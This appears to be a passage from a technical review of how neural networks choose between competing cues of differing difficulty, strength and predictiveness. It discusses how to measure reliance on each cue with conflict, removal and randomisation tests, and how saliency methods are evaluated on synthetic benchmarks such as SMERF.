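Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, varied how cues were coded in images while drawing each cue with 27 pixels. The images are 30 × 30 pixels, black or white, and fall into three classes. One cue is a scatter of pixels that is spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in a corner. The other is a set of three small symbols placed at random. One plus sign and two crosses indicate the first class, two plus signs and one cross the second, and three plus signs the third.

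To measure difficulty, Wolnitza and Dellen trained networks on one cue at a time. The networks took an average of 95 epochs (passes through the training set) to learn the scatter and 849 to learn the symbols, though training was capped at 1,000 epochs and some runs may have reached that limit. A network trained on both cues together then scored 96% on images with only the scatter and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. The scatter was also very slightly less predictive, since networks trained on it alone reached 99.25% accuracy and networks trained on the symbols alone reached 100%. When Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the images a scatter from the wrong class, a network with 100 hidden units scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on scatters alone. Making the easy cue less predictive therefore got the network to learn the hard cue, even though the symbols hadn't changed.

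Adding a second cue can make the first harder to read, even when both indicate the same class. The accuracy of a network trained only on symbols fell from 100% to 68% when the test images also contained the matching scatter. Single-cue training therefore measures how difficult a cue is by itself, and the builder should also measure its difficulty in images that contain the second cue, for example with scatters assigned at random.

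### Reading cues from untrained networks

Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability before any training. Each of their Trifeature images is 224 × 224 pixels and shows one object, which has one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The object fits in a 128 × 128 square, which they rotated by up to 45 degrees either way and placed at random. Each texture is recognisable from a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. They drew 100 versions of each of the thousand combinations, and from these 100,000 images they could select datasets in which two of the properties matched at any chosen rate.

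They ran the images through two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with their initial random weights. They then trained linear probes to name the shape, colour or texture from the activations, using images in which the three properties were uncorrelated. In both networks the probes decoded colour best, then shape, then texture, all above the 14% chance level. Probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It isn't surprising that an untrained network carries this information, because even random filters respond differently to red and blue.

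Hermann and Lampinen next trained the same architectures on pairs of perfect duplicates. When shape and colour both determined the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. In some layers shape was less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label. When shape and texture were the duplicates, shape was more decodable than texture. In both cases, the more decodable cue had also been more decodable in the untrained networks. They suggest probing an untrained network to predict which cues a trained one will use, since this takes little compute. However, two pairs of cues are weak evidence for a general rule, and these image experiments measured what probes could decode, not what the networks used.

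They also trained networks on a cue that determined the label while a second cue matched it at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The second cue's decodability stayed at or below the untrained level at most match rates, and rose slightly above that level only at 0.9.

### An easy cue at 0.8 against a hard cue at 0.9

Hermann and Lampinen built 32-bit strings containing two cues that differ in difficulty and whose predictiveness can be set separately. The first 16 bits hold an easy, linear cue, and the other 16 hold a hard XOR cue. To make each example, they chose a label and, separately for each half, flipped it with a probability of one minus that cue's predictiveness. They then drew each half at random from the 16-bit strings that encode its resulting label. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each cue by testing it on strings in which the other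 cue was uninformative.

When the linear cue was barely predictive, the network relied on the XOR cue. As the linear cue became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the XOR cue less. When the linear cue's predictiveness was 0.8, the network already relied on it more than on the XOR cue, although the most accurate rule was still to follow the XOR cue, which was right on 90% of examples.

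A shortage of data can't explain this result. There are only 120 ways to choose two bits from 16, so a program could test the XOR of every pair against the 256 labels. The right pair's XOR would match about 90% of them, and the others about half. The network also learned the XOR cue from the same number of examples when the linear cue was weak.

The order of learning is a better explanation. With the linear cue at 0.65, linear probes could read it from the untrained network about 75% of the time but couldn't read the XOR cue at all. Even probes with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, recovered the XOR cue only slightly better. The network learned the linear cue first, then relied on it less as it learned the XOR cue, though it never stopped using it entirely. At higher settings, the linear cue may already predict so many labels correctly that little error is left to push the network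 towards the XOR cue.

Paren's 2026 experiments suggest that easier competing cues don't always make a hard cue harder to learn. Each dataset contained five weak cues with a predictiveness of 0.6 and one parity cue that was always right. With 8,000 training examples and weak cues of 4 or 6 bits each, both architectures that Paren tested struggled to learn the parity cue once it had 10 or more bits. With weak cues of 2 bits each, the easiest setting, both failed only when the parity cue had 14 or more bits. Longer weak cues also add irrelevant bits that the network must learn to ignore, so these settings differ in more than how easy the weak cues are.

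### The two-number generator

Hermann and colleagues built their 2023 testbed to set predictiveness and amplification independently, and on a continuous scale. It produces each example in five steps:

1. Draw the label y, either −1 or +1, with equal probability.
2. Draw two numbers, z_s and z_c, from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and variance 1. Within each class their correlation is σ.
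3. Multiply each number by its amplification, α_s or α_c, and by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. This turns each number into a vector of 100 values.
4. For a nested cue, pass the vector through one or more random layers.
5. Add the two vectors to get the input.

The letter s stands for "shortcut", the cue that is more available but no more predictive, and c stands for "core", the other cue. The sign of a cue indicates a label, so the builder sets the cue's mean to μ = Φ⁻¹(ρ) to get a predictiveness of ρ. The mean is 1.036 for a predictiveness of 0.85 and 1.282 for 0.90.

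Amplification multiplies a cue's class means and its spread within each class by the same factor, so the two classes overlap exactly as much as before. The generator adds no background noise, so without nesting, a linear reader with enough precision can recover both numbers exactly at any amplification. Amplification therefore changes only the cue's strength, which is difficult to do with a faint mark on a photograph.

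### How much weight should the weaker cue get?

A network that gives some weight to the shortcut isn't necessarily making a mistake. When each cue is a number with its own noise, the best classifier usually combines the two, just as one would combine two thermometers of different quality. For this generator, the best classifier takes a weighted sum of z_s and z_c and returns its sign, with weights in the proportion

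(μ_s − σμ_c) : (μ_c − σμ_s).

Each cue loses weight to the extent that the other already supplies the same reading. For predictiveness 0.85 and 0.90 and a within-class correlation of 0.6, the shortcut's weight is 1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282 = 0.267, and the core cue's weight is 1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036 = 0.660. The ideal weight on the shortcut is thus about 0.4 times the ideal weight on the core cue. Other correlations give quite different answers:

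| Within-class correlation | Ideal weight on the shortcut, relative to the core cue | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 95.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 0.81 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | 90.5% |

The shortcut's weight turns negative once the correlation passes μ_s/μ_c, which is about 0.81. The two cues then share most of their noise, and the shortcut is more useful for measuring that noise than for predicting the label. Subtracting part of the shortcut from the core cue cancels some of the shared noise. The shortcut is similar to the suppressors that Clark and colleagues describe, except that it predicts the label by itself.

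Accuracy is a poor test of whether a network has found these weights. At a correlation of 0.6, a classifier that weights both cues equally is right 90.2% of the time, only half a percentage point below the ideal classifier. On the 1,000 validation examples that Hermann and colleagues used, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is almost one percentage point, which is larger than that difference. Reliance on the shortcut should therefore be measured separately and compared with the ideal classifier's reliance. The ideal classifier's reliance is zero only in the table's 0.81 row, so zero would be the wrong baseline for the other rows.

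### Reliance and bias

Hermann and colleagues test each trained network on a grid of 900 probe inputs, which combines 30 values of z_s with 30 values of z_c. Each range runs from three times below zero to three times above it, in units of that cue's mean. In the grid the two cues are unrelated, so half the inputs are conflict examples. With ŷ for the network's prediction and n for the number of probe inputs, they define

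reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

With predictions coded as 0 and 1, reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core cue, and 0 for one that agrees with each equally often. (With predictions coded as −1 and +1, the same formula would run from −2 to 2.)

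In the worked case, the ideal classifier agrees with the core cue on about 92% of the grid and with the shortcut on about 58%, which gives a reliance of −0.67. A network with a reliance of zero has a bias of 0.67 towards the shortcut, even though it looks balanced. A network with equal weights has a reliance of −0.19 and a bias of 0.48. Hermann and colleagues draw the decision boundary of a network with a bias of 0.53, which at these settings would mean that it weights the two cues about equally. They give the range of bias as −1 to +1, but a network that follows only the shortcut would have a bias of 1.67 here.

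Because the formula takes absolute values, it ignores the direction in which a network uses a cue. When the correlation is 0.6 and the core cue's predictiveness is 0.90, the ideal weight on the shortcut is negative if the shortcut's predictiveness is below about 0.78. A network that gives such a shortcut a positive weight of the right size gets a bias of zero, even though it uses the cue in the wrong direction. Researchers should therefore also publish the signed sums for weakly predictive shortcuts.

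### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

In the main experiment, Hermann and colleagues fixed the core cue's predictiveness at 0.9 and the within-class correlation at 0.6. They varied the shortcut's predictiveness up to 0.9 and its amplification relative to the core cue. For every combination, they trained ten eight-layer fully connected networks on 3,200 examples each. When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core cue even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern was similar at correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

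The size of the bias depended on the network. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and its predictiveness at 0.85, deeper networks had larger biases on the same data. When the cues were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than linear networks of the same size. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias, while linear networks stayed relatively close to the ideal.

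Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues had the same amplification, the networks relied too much on the one behind fewer random layers. This result is an average of only three runs per setting.

For images, Hermann and colleagues turned the two numbers into the colours of a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. Because both cues are colours, their areas can differ while the coding stays the same. The circle's area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, became more biased towards the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias was present even if the circle's colour was the less predictive cue. The condition with equal areas is an important control because it would reveal a bias towards circles that doesn't depend on their size.

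### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why nonlinearity matters. Training a very wide network approximates a simpler procedure in which a fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, determines how much fitting one input changes the output for the other. In a linear network the kernel depends only on the dot product of the two inputs, while in a ReLU network it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

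They find the functions that each kernel can learn from the two-cue data, rescale one cue slightly, and calculate how far the predictions change. In a linear network the predictions are equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification. In a two-layer ReLU network the sensitivities differ, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and mean. If the shortcut has a predictiveness of 0.85 and the core cue 0.90, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core cue's.

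This result shows which sensitivity is larger, but not by how much. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, so the difference could be tiny in practice. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the spread within each class is very small. With so little spread, both cues are almost always right, and μ measures how far apart the classes are instead of how often the cue is wrong.

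Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the small-spread assumption for a related reason. They trained a two-layer network on four clusters of points and varied how many points belonged to each. When the spread was very small, changing the cluster sizes did not move the decision boundary. When the spread was larger, the boundary tilted towards the cue that the bigger clusters carried. A theory that assumes no spread therefore leaves out the effect of how often a cue occurs, which is one of the things a testbed is designed to vary.

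### Photographs of birds and faces

Hermann and colleagues looked for the same effects in natural images using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water and labelled by type of bird. They kept the bird's predictiveness at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate where they conflicted. The gap between the two accuracies was much wider than for an ideal classifier with the same two cues. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the label was "attractive" and the second cue was a smile.

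They then weakened the background by enlarging the bird, removing up to eight of the nine squares of a grid over the image, turning the background grey, blurring it, or adding noise. In general, the less visible or detailed the background was, the more the networks relied on the bird. This held for networks trained from scratch and for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which they trained only the final layer.

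These manipulations change strength and decodability together. Enlarging the bird strengthens the bird cue but weakens the background cue, and heavy blur can make a lake look like a field. The photographs show that the background's appearance matters as well as its match rate, but only the generated data can vary strength and decodability separately.

### Can decodability be defined apart from an architecture?

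A mark's pixel area is a property of the image, but how easily the mark can be decoded depends on the model reading it. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't affect how well a fully connected network learns, because its architecture doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so shapes are much harder for it to learn from the scrambled images, even though they carry the same information as the originals. Similarly, XOR is hard for a weighted sum, but a unit that multiplies two inputs coded as −1 and +1 computes it in one step.

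Hermann and Lampinen's probes show this dependence. In one of their datasets, each image is a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Either letter could be decoded with more than 60% accuracy from an untrained AlexNet, compared with about 25% from an untrained ResNet-50. Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order in both networks, so a ranking may carry over between similar architectures even when the accuracies don't.

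Orders may not carry over between less similar architectures. Paren compared fully connected networks with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on single parity cues. The transformers did better with a low match rate and worse with a long string. A transformer might therefore learn a short, unreliable cue where a fully connected network learns a long, reliable one. Paren cautions that the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and regularisation, so the results reflect these choices as well as the architecture. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters and colleagues (2026) found that LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, generally failed to learn logical functions from noisy inputs, while transformers learned only some of them.

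How available a cue is depends on the training budget, even for a single architecture. Paren's transformer reached 76% accuracy on an 18-bit parity cue after 10,000 training steps with 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it stayed at chance. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it reached 100%. A builder who tests a cue with a larger dataset may therefore find it less available, even though its appearance hasn't changed.

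Paren lists several proposed definitions of a simple cue, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters needed to learn the cue, and its linear decodability before training. He expects them to usually agree, except on carefully constructed functions. Test datasets contain many such functions, so a builder can't assume that a cue that is simple by one definition is also simple by the others.

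Lim and colleagues propose a measure that includes the architecture explicitly. Let g be the list of labels that a cue assigns to the images and K the network's tangent kernel on those images. They define availability as

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where the double bars denote the overall size of a vector or matrix. The value is high when the cue lines up with the patterns that the network learns fastest. On handwritten digits with a patch in one corner, it rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, with the patch's match rate fixed at 95%.

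However, this measure doesn't fully separate availability from the other quantities. In their analysis of linear networks, which patterns are learned fastest also depends on how many images share a cue, so changing the match rate can change the availability score. Computing the kernel on a fixed set of images in which the cues are uncorrelated would avoid this. Their evidence from Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs is also partly circular, because they chose the "shortcut labels" for those datasets from the trained network's predictions and then found that these labels had a higher availability than the true ones.

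Another option is to measure how easily a probe learns a cue, as well as how accurate the probe becomes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe learns a cue from a few examples, the remaining labels take few bits to send and the total is small. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies this measure to pairs of cues in GPT-2, an early language model. On its sentiment tasks, the misleading cue took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the intended one. This ratio appears to matter in practice. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes earlier experiments that linked it to the amount of training data a language model needed before it relied on the intended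 cue.

The timing of a probe also matters. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy cue (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd) through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy cue accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the final hidden layer and the hard cue for about 5%. Training on the hard cue first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A cue's prominence after training therefore depends on the order of learning, and is a poor guide to how much the output depends on that cue.

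When building a testbed, it is therefore better to measure decodability before the main experiment, on the same architecture. The builder can probe the untrained network, train it on each cue alone with the other assigned at random, and adjust the marks until both cues take about the same number of steps to learn. Enlarging one mark then changes a known balance. Without this step, even marks of equal area may already differ greatly in training time, as Wolnitza and Dellen's did by a factor of nine.

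## How can one tell which cue a trained model uses?

To find out which of two duplicate cues a network learned, the tester has to change the cues and record what happens to the output, because test accuracy can't show this. The tester can make the two cues conflict, remove one, give one a random value, or remove both. Models that work differently can respond identically to any one of these tests, so it usually takes several to tell them apart.

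### Three models that all follow cue A

Suppose cues A and B each have the value +1 when they point to heads, −1 when they point to tails, and 0 when they are missing from the image. A model turns these values into a score. It answers "heads" if the score is positive, answers "tails" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. Three models do this differently:

- The A-only model uses A as its score.
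- The weighted model computes 3A + B.
- The backup model uses A if A is present, and B otherwise.

In the training images both cues are present and always right, so all three models are 100% accurate. Their scores differ once the tester changes the cues:

| Image | A-only | Weighted | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to heads | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| A points to heads, B to tails | +1 | +2 | +1 |
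| A points to tails, B to heads | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| A missing, B points to heads | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B missing, A points to heads | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Both missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models follow A on every conflict example, even though only the A-only model ignores B, so conflict examples alone cannot tell them apart. Removing A reduces the A-only model to guessing, while the other two still get every label right by following B. Removing B instead distinguishes those two, because the weighted model's score drops from 4 to 3 and the backup model's score stays the same.

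The weighted model answers "heads" with or without B, so the tester has to record scores as well as labels. Scores work better than probabilities because the usual conversion turns scores of 4 and 3 into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, and if the scores were ten times larger, both probabilities would round to 1.

Removing both cues shows whether the model uses either of them. Removing only A or only B does not lower the accuracy of the weighted and backup models, or of a model that ignores both cues and uses the photograph's brightness instead. Removing both lowers the weighted and backup models to chance accuracy but does not affect the brightness model.

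Randomising A, so that its value in each image is unrelated to the label, reduces all three models to 50% accuracy. The backup model doesn't use B, because every image still has some value of A. Randomisation therefore measures how much a model depends on A when A is present, but it can't reveal a backup.

### Scoring conflict examples

The best-known conflict examples come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Each of its 1,280 images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks named the texture's class more often than the shape's, while people did the opposite. The usual score for a network is its number of shape answers divided by its total number of shape and texture answers.

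Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that this ratio does not show how often the network recognised either cue. A network that names the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's on 2% gets the same score as one that names them on 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not improved on shapes.

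A second problem is that the usual evaluation includes only a short list of labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't on the list, its answer is counted as "cat". On average, the convolutional networks that Kim, Lee and colleagues tested named the shape's class on 4% of images and the texture's on 21% when any label was allowed, compared with 20% and 30% with the short list. These averages would give a shape score of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the short list. It is therefore better to allow every label and publish how often the network followed A, followed B or gave some other answer.

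The result also depends on how strong each cue is in the conflict images. The style-transfer software that made the shape-texture images also spread the texture over the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced this background with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. In a testbed with planted cues, the conflict images should therefore show each cue at the strength it had in training, or the test will compare the cues at strengths the network never learned from.

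### Removing unequal amounts of information

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter, and disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after the smoothing but only 28% after the shuffling. People kept 76% after the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

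However, a large drop in accuracy can mean either that the network relied heavily on the cue or that the change destroyed a lot of information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to separate the two by measuring the damage without using the tested network. They describe every image by the same hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within classes. The damage is

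1 − J(changed images) / J(original images).

They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This reversal may be due less to matching the damage than to the smoother distortion that Jiang and colleagues used in place of the shuffle. In their initial comparison, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from this distortion.

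Planted cues largely avoid this difficulty. The builder can produce the same image without the mark and use the joint table to calculate exactly how much information about the label this removes.

### A removed cue can be an unfamiliar input

Removing a cue from an image may change a network's output because of the blank space left behind, not because of the missing information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classified a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Across the test images, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they were largely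 unrelated to what was still visible.

This also affects tests of attribution methods. One common test blacks out the regions that a method ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. When Jain and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-50 with four sets of rankings, one of them random, all four changed predictions at about the same rate.

Vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, had much less trouble, because the researchers could leave patches out instead of painting them black. The ResNet also improved after training on images with half the patches blacked out at random. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) similarly recommends changing how the network is trained, since its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random initial weights. *Missingness Bias Calibration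 in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead corrects the shift in the network's predictions.

With duplicate cues, training on incomplete images can change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. An image without A still contains B and still has a label, so training on it rewards the network for learning B and could turn an A-only model into a backup model. The tester also has to consider whether blank space carries information, because if only one class has a mark, removing the mark makes an image look like the other class.

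### Randomising a cue

Randomising a cue replaces it with a value the network saw in training instead of leaving a blank. For example, a red 1 might become a green 1. Editing can still leave traces, so the tester needs a control with the same edits.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out the objects in photographs from nine broad classes and pasted each onto the background of another photograph, taken either from the same class or from a random one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Of the total drop of 19.9 percentage points, 13.9 appear even when the background still indicates the right class, so only the remaining 6.0 measure how much the network relied on the background's class.

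Randomisation can also produce combinations that never occurred in training. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Shuffling one feature at a time to measure its importance can exaggerate the importance of correlated features. In a simulation with ten numerical features whose true weights were known, five features had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct for linear models. Shuffling created combinations of features with little or no data nearby, so the flexible models had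 to extrapolate, and their erratic predictions made the correlated features look more important.

Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features, or removing the feature and training a new model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes conditional methods. If cues A and B are perfect duplicates, neither conditional shuffling nor retraining can identify which one the model uses. All images with the same value of B have the same value of A, so shuffling A among them changes nothing. A new model trained without A uses B and is just as accurate, whichever cue the first model used.

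The tester therefore can't avoid unfamiliar combinations when the duplicates are perfect. Imperfect cues reduce the problem because some training images are already conflict examples. A tester who randomises should ideally cover every combination of cues, as Hermann and colleagues do with the grid behind their reliance formula and Scimeca and colleagues with the measure they call unbiased accuracy.

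### SMERF: training on nearly every combination

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) choose a rule in advance, train a network on enough combinations to make it learn that rule, and then check whether saliency maps highlight the objects that the rule uses. They call this SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework).

Its TextBox images are 64 × 64 pixels with a black background. Each can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small one of 4 × 4, in random positions that don't overlap. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Seven rules assign the labels:

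| Rule | How it assigns labels 0 and 1 | Combinations with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Letter | 0 for A, 1 for B | 8 |
| Both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Conditional 1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: go by the letter | 10 |
| Conditional 2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: go by the letter | 10 |
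| Conditional 3 | With the small box: go by the letter. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| Conditional 4 | With the large box: go by the letter. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

The letter and conditional rules leave out combinations that need a letter but don't have one. The large-box and letter rules are "simple" because each depends on a single object, and the other five are "complex".

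Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar trained a separate convolutional network for each rule, on 2,000 to 15,000 images per combination. They then tested each network on 400 or 500 new images of each combination. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the two simple rules and between 90% and 100% for the complex ones. It was lowest for images with both boxes and a B under the third conditional rule.

They tested ten well-known saliency methods:

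- Gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image.
- DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard negative values while calculating a similar quantity.
- Deep Taylor Decomposition, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass credit back through the network one layer at a time.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one.
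- Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer.
- DeepSHAP approximates the game-theoretic rule for dividing a payoff.

Together with variants and one further method, Input × Gradient, this made fifteen versions.

### How well the saliency maps did

The main score measures how much the highlighted pixels overlap with the relevant object. If the object covers K pixels, the evaluation blurs the map and selects the K most highlighted pixels. It then divides the number of pixels in both the selection and the object by the number in either. A map passes if the result is above 0.5, which requires more than two thirds of the selected pixels to fall on the object, or at least 67 of 100 for the large box.

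Overlap can miss credit that a map gives to the wrong object. Suppose a map gives each pixel of the relevant object a value of 1 and each pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. The selection takes only the brightest pixels, so the overlap is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar therefore also measure the share of all credit that falls on each object. In their example of such a map, the relevant object gets 0.75 and the irrelevant one 0.24. They again use 0.5 as the threshold.

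For the simple rules, most methods gave the relevant object more than half the credit on average, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. All methods did worse when irrelevant objects were also in the image, although the rule hadn't changed. Only one version, a variant of DeepLIFT, passed on every combination with both relevant and irrelevant objects under both simple rules.

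For the five complex rules, no method reached an average overlap of 0.5. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reached an average of 0.5 by share of credit, but still failed in many individual cases. Only a variant of LRP passed on every combination that had both relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so for only one rule, the both-boxes rule. Results were similar for two larger architectures, AlexNet and VGG16.

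Images with the large box and a B, but no small box, were especially difficult. The second conditional rule gives them the label 0, and the letter is irrelevant by SMERF's standard because changing it doesn't change the label. Thirteen of the fifteen versions had their lowest share of credit on this combination, and most gave more credit to the letter than to the box. The standard may be slightly unfair to methods that consider what happens when several objects disappear together. They could reasonably give the letter some credit, since it would decide the label if the large box were missing.

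In practice, a user would look at the maps to find out which rule a network follows. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so its maps were little help. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar illustrate this in their conference slides by showing maps from four networks and asking whether any relies only on the letter. Two do, but the maps don't make this clear.

The results were worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Every method's worst result by share of credit was then far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar report that the networks were still accurate, at 99% for the simple rules and 93% to 99% for the complex ones. But these are overall figures for each rule, so checking each combination matters here too. With twelve equally common combinations, a network could be 93% accurate overall and still be wrong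 on 84% of the images of one combination.

### Why the rule is known, and how deleting combinations hides it

Twelve combinations and two possible labels allow 2¹² = 4,096 rules. A network that is accurate on all twelve combinations can be following only one of these rules. If two combinations have no label, four rules remain, but they differ only on those two combinations. SMERF's design therefore establishes which objects affect the network's predicted label, but not which part of an object the network detects.

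Removal is also safer in this design. Taking the large box out of an image with an A leaves an image with only an A, and the training data usually contain thousands of these. The exceptions are the unlabelled combinations, such as images without a letter under the letter rule.

All of this depends on the conflict combinations. Suppose the builder keeps only the images in which the large box appears with a B, or an A appears without the large box. The small box may be present or absent. The large box and the letter are now perfect duplicates, and four of the seven rules assign exactly the same labels:

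| Objects in the image | Large box rule | Letter rule | Conditional 1 | Conditional 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | | | |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, small box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, large box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, both boxes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Deleted** | | | | |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, small box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, large box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, both boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

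As with the red 1s and green 5s, 100% accuracy doesn't show which rule a network follows, so the correct saliency map is also unknown. For an image with a B and the large box, SMERF's standard requires the map to highlight the box if the network follows either of two rules, and the letter if it follows either of the other two.

The tester can still find out which rule a network learned by testing it on the four deleted combinations, because each rule gives a different pattern of labels on them. Training doesn't determine the network's outputs on these combinations, so they may match none of the four patterns or vary from image to image. For the same reason, the tester has to repeat this check for every trained network, even when two networks differ only in their random initial weights.

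### The choice of task can confound a test

Another way to test a saliency method is to compare its maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. If the two maps look alike, they don't seem to depend on the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation failed this check in earlier work, while the plain gradient passed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task may cause such failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map highlights the digit for the trained network and may also highlight it for the random network. The two maps can therefore match even if the method works perfectly.

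They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses, and the images affect the map as well. To isolate the network's effect, they average over the tasks that an image could have come from:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Testing on a single standard task measures only one term of this sum, and that term can be close to zero when the others are not.

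To show this, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones. On complete digits, Guided Backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They also added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, and trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. In the published examples, both saliency methods highlighted the object that each network had been trained to identify. The methods also highlighted the right photograph in pairs of small photographs where only one determined the label.

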